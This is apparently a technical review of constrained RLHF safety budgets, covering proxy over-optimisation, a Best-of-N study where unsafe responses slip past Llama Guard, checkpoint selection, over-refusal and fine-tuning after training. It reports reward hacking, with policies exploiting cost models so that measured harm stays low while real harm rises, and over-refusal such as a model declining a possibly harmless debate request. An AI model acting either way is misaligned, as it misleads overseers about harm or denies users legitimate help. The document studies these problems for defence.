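Over-optimisation means that a policy's score from a learned model keeps improving after people stop seeing improvement in its responses. In constrained RLHF, the dangerous form is when the policy learns to produce harmful responses to which the cost model assigns too low a cost. The measured cost then stays within the limit and λ stays low while real harm rises.

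Human labels are expensive, so researchers often study the problem with a substitute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how a large "gold" reward model replaces human annotators and provides the labels used to train smaller proxy models. Researchers then train a policy on a proxy and check whether the gold score rises with the proxy score.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested their constraints on GPT-2, which they trained to continue everyday conversations. They used one reward for matching the words of a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. Instead of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality as the evaluation score. Training on either reward alone raised this score and then lowered it. They called the reward's value when the score peaked its proxy point. Because the two rewards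 were correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, and the researchers estimated it by fitting a surface to results from several runs.

Their best method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each reward exactly at its proxy point. Because the target is exact, the multiplier can become negative and push a reward back down after it overshoots. This method did slightly better than one that only required each reward to reach its proxy point. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers had tuned those weights over ten runs. Targets set 10% too high or too low gave worse results. Maximising the rewards while capping each one did less well, probably because the objective conflicted with the caps and made training unstable.

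A variant searched for the proxy points during a single run, which saved a lot of computation. Every version still needed some access to the true evaluation. For a safety limit, that would mean collecting new human labels during training.

The experiment did not involve harm or human ratings, but it suggests a reason not to set a safety budget as low as possible. A moderate budget limits how much the policy exploits the cost model, because training stops pushing the cost down once λ falls. A very strict budget keeps λ high and may push the policy toward responses whose low predicted costs do not indicate low harm.

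*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* tested the method of Moskovitz and colleagues on a larger policy, Alpaca-7B, with a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters and three smaller proxy reward models. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. A constant learned score therefore doesn't guarantee constant quality, and harm may also change while the cost stays at its budget.

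The same experiments suggest that unfamiliar responses are the cause. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when responses contained only tokens that were plausible given the proxy's training data, but on only 58.10% for other responses, which became more common as training went on. The paper's method assigns a very low value to unfamiliar tokens and reached the highest gold reward of the methods tested. It had no cost limit, and the researchers leave training with several scoring models to future work.

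The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressive optimisation against an imperfect proxy inevitably harms true quality once the policy is far from its reference. "Inevitably" may be too strong, since runs that penalised unfamiliar tokens kept improving at distances where runs with a KL penalty had begun to decline.

More direct evidence about safety scores comes from an experiment that selected among a model's responses without training the model. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, sampled up to 256 responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, discarded those that the safety filter Llama Guard rejected, and returned the remaining response with the highest reward. With a single sample, a separate classifier judged 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter to be unsafe. With 256 samples, the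 percentage of returned responses judged unsafe rose to 13.4% with the reward model from Safe RLHF but fell to 6.8% with a different reward model, although the sampled responses and the filter were the same.

The increase came from unsafe responses that passed the filter and outscored the safe ones. If such responses make up 1% of samples and score higher than every safe response, picking the highest-scoring of 100 samples returns one about 63% of the time, and picking the highest-scoring of 500 does so about 99% of the time. A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how it will perform when the responses it passes are searched for high rewards. Constrained training searches in a similar way, so its cost model may well have the same weakness, but Wachi and colleagues didn't test that.

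### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers can detect over-optimisation by scoring several checkpoints from the same run with both the cost model and an independent judge. If the cost model's scores stay level or fall while the judge's harm ratings rise, the later checkpoints are over-optimised.

*Safe RLHF* used a procedure of this kind for all the methods it compared. The researchers evaluated models from different steps of each run to find one that had trained enough but not too much. They combined human ratings on a small test set with scores from reward and cost models trained on the data from all three rounds. Only the models that did well went on to the full evaluation by GPT-4 and people.

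This procedure is sensible and takes fairly few resources, but the combined cost model was trained on the same labels as the cost models used in training, so it probably shared some of their errors. The human ratings matter more. Because of this procedure, the published results describe selected checkpoints, and a developer who keeps the last checkpoint may do worse.

Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest measured harm rate also makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true harm rate of 5%, and developers test each on a different set of 100 prompts. There is a 72% chance that at least one will show a rate of 2% or less. The final test therefore needs prompts that developers did not use to choose the checkpoint.

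### Over-refusal after safety training

A limit on harm does not stop a model from refusing harmless requests. *Safe RLHF* reports large gains in helpfulness but no refusal rate for harmless requests. In one of its examples, Beaver-v2 offered some arguments when asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, but Beaver-v3 refused. The paper presents the refusal as an improvement, but the request might be harmless, for example if it came from a student preparing for a debate.

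Han tested constrained training for over-refusal, with a separate limit on it. With Jev as the scorer, the models refused 2–4% of 100 harmless but risky-looking requests under every harm budget, compared with 3% before training. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 40.9% to 53.9% as the harm budget tightened. Under the stricter judge, over-refusal was 3–7%. These are good results, but the test was small. For 4 refusals in 100, the exact 95% confidence interval is 1.1% to 9.9%, just below the 10% limit.

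Training without a limit on refusals can end much worse, as it did for Llama3.1-8B in the adversarial game described earlier.

### Fine-tuning after the constrained run

The multiplier acts only during constrained training. If developers later fine-tune the model to write better code or longer answers, and the new objective has no cost term, nothing in it keeps harm within the old budget.

In the two-response example, suppose constrained training ends with 20% harmful responses, and that policy becomes the reference for a second run on reward alone, with β still at 0.5. The odds of the harmful response rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e², or 1.85, so its share rises from 20% to 65%. The KL penalty keeps the new policy near the constrained one but doesn't preserve the limit.

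How quickly this happens in real models trained with a safety budget is unknown. Neither *Safe RLHF* nor Han tested a finished model after further fine-tuning without the constraint. *Safe RLHF* did train its model over several rounds, but each later round enforced its own budget. Developers can keep the cost and multiplier in later stages of reinforcement learning, or use a constraint designed for supervised fine-tuning, such as Entesari and Fazlyab's limit on how far the probability of safe answers may fall. In either case, they need to repeat the acceptance tests after every change to the weights.

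### Model size and use by developers

The evidence for safety budgets comes mostly from small models. *Safe RLHF* used models with 7 billion parameters, the high-confidence method used 1.5 to 3 billion, and Han used 2 billion, with one check at 8 billion. In that check, the model already met the limit before training. The calibrated multiplier correctly stayed inactive, while the uncalibrated budget raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%. These results may not carry over to the largest models, because a much more capable policy might be better at finding a cost model's errors.

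These papers include no commercial model trained with a safety multiplier, so it remains unclear whether any large developer uses one. *Safe RLHF* cites Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, as an example of the older approach, in which developers adjust the relative weights of the scores by hand.

### From symptom to remedy

Several of these causes can occur together, so it is worth labelling a fresh sample of responses before changing any settings.

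| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| λ is still rising at the last step | The run was too short, or the budget is unattainable | Train for longer, and relax the budget if the cost has levelled off |
| λ is at its cap and the cost is over budget | The cap is too low, or the scorer overstates harm | Calibrate the scorer first, then raise the cap |
| λ is near zero but people find too much harm | The scorer understates harm | Calibrate it on labels from the whole run |
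| λ rises but behaviour barely changes | GRPO's scaling cancels the penalty | Standardise reward and cost separately, or leave advantages unscaled |
| λ and the cost keep swinging | The multiplier reacts too late | Use smaller steps, optimistic updates or a proportional term |
| The learned cost is steady while judged harm rises | Over-optimisation | Use an earlier checkpoint, and retrain the cost model on recent responses |
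| The average is within budget but some responses are very harmful | Safe responses offset harmful ones | Limit positive costs or the costliest tenth of responses |
| Harm is low but the model refuses many harmless requests | The harm budget is too strict, or refusals have no limit | Add a limit on refusals and relax the harm budget |
| The model passes on training prompts and fails on new ones | The training prompts are too narrow | Add red-team prompts and train again |
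| Seeds give very different results | Early scores differ by chance, and the run is too short to recover | Use larger batches and longer runs |
| Harm returns after later fine-tuning | The later objective has no safety limit | Keep the limit in later stages and repeat the tests |
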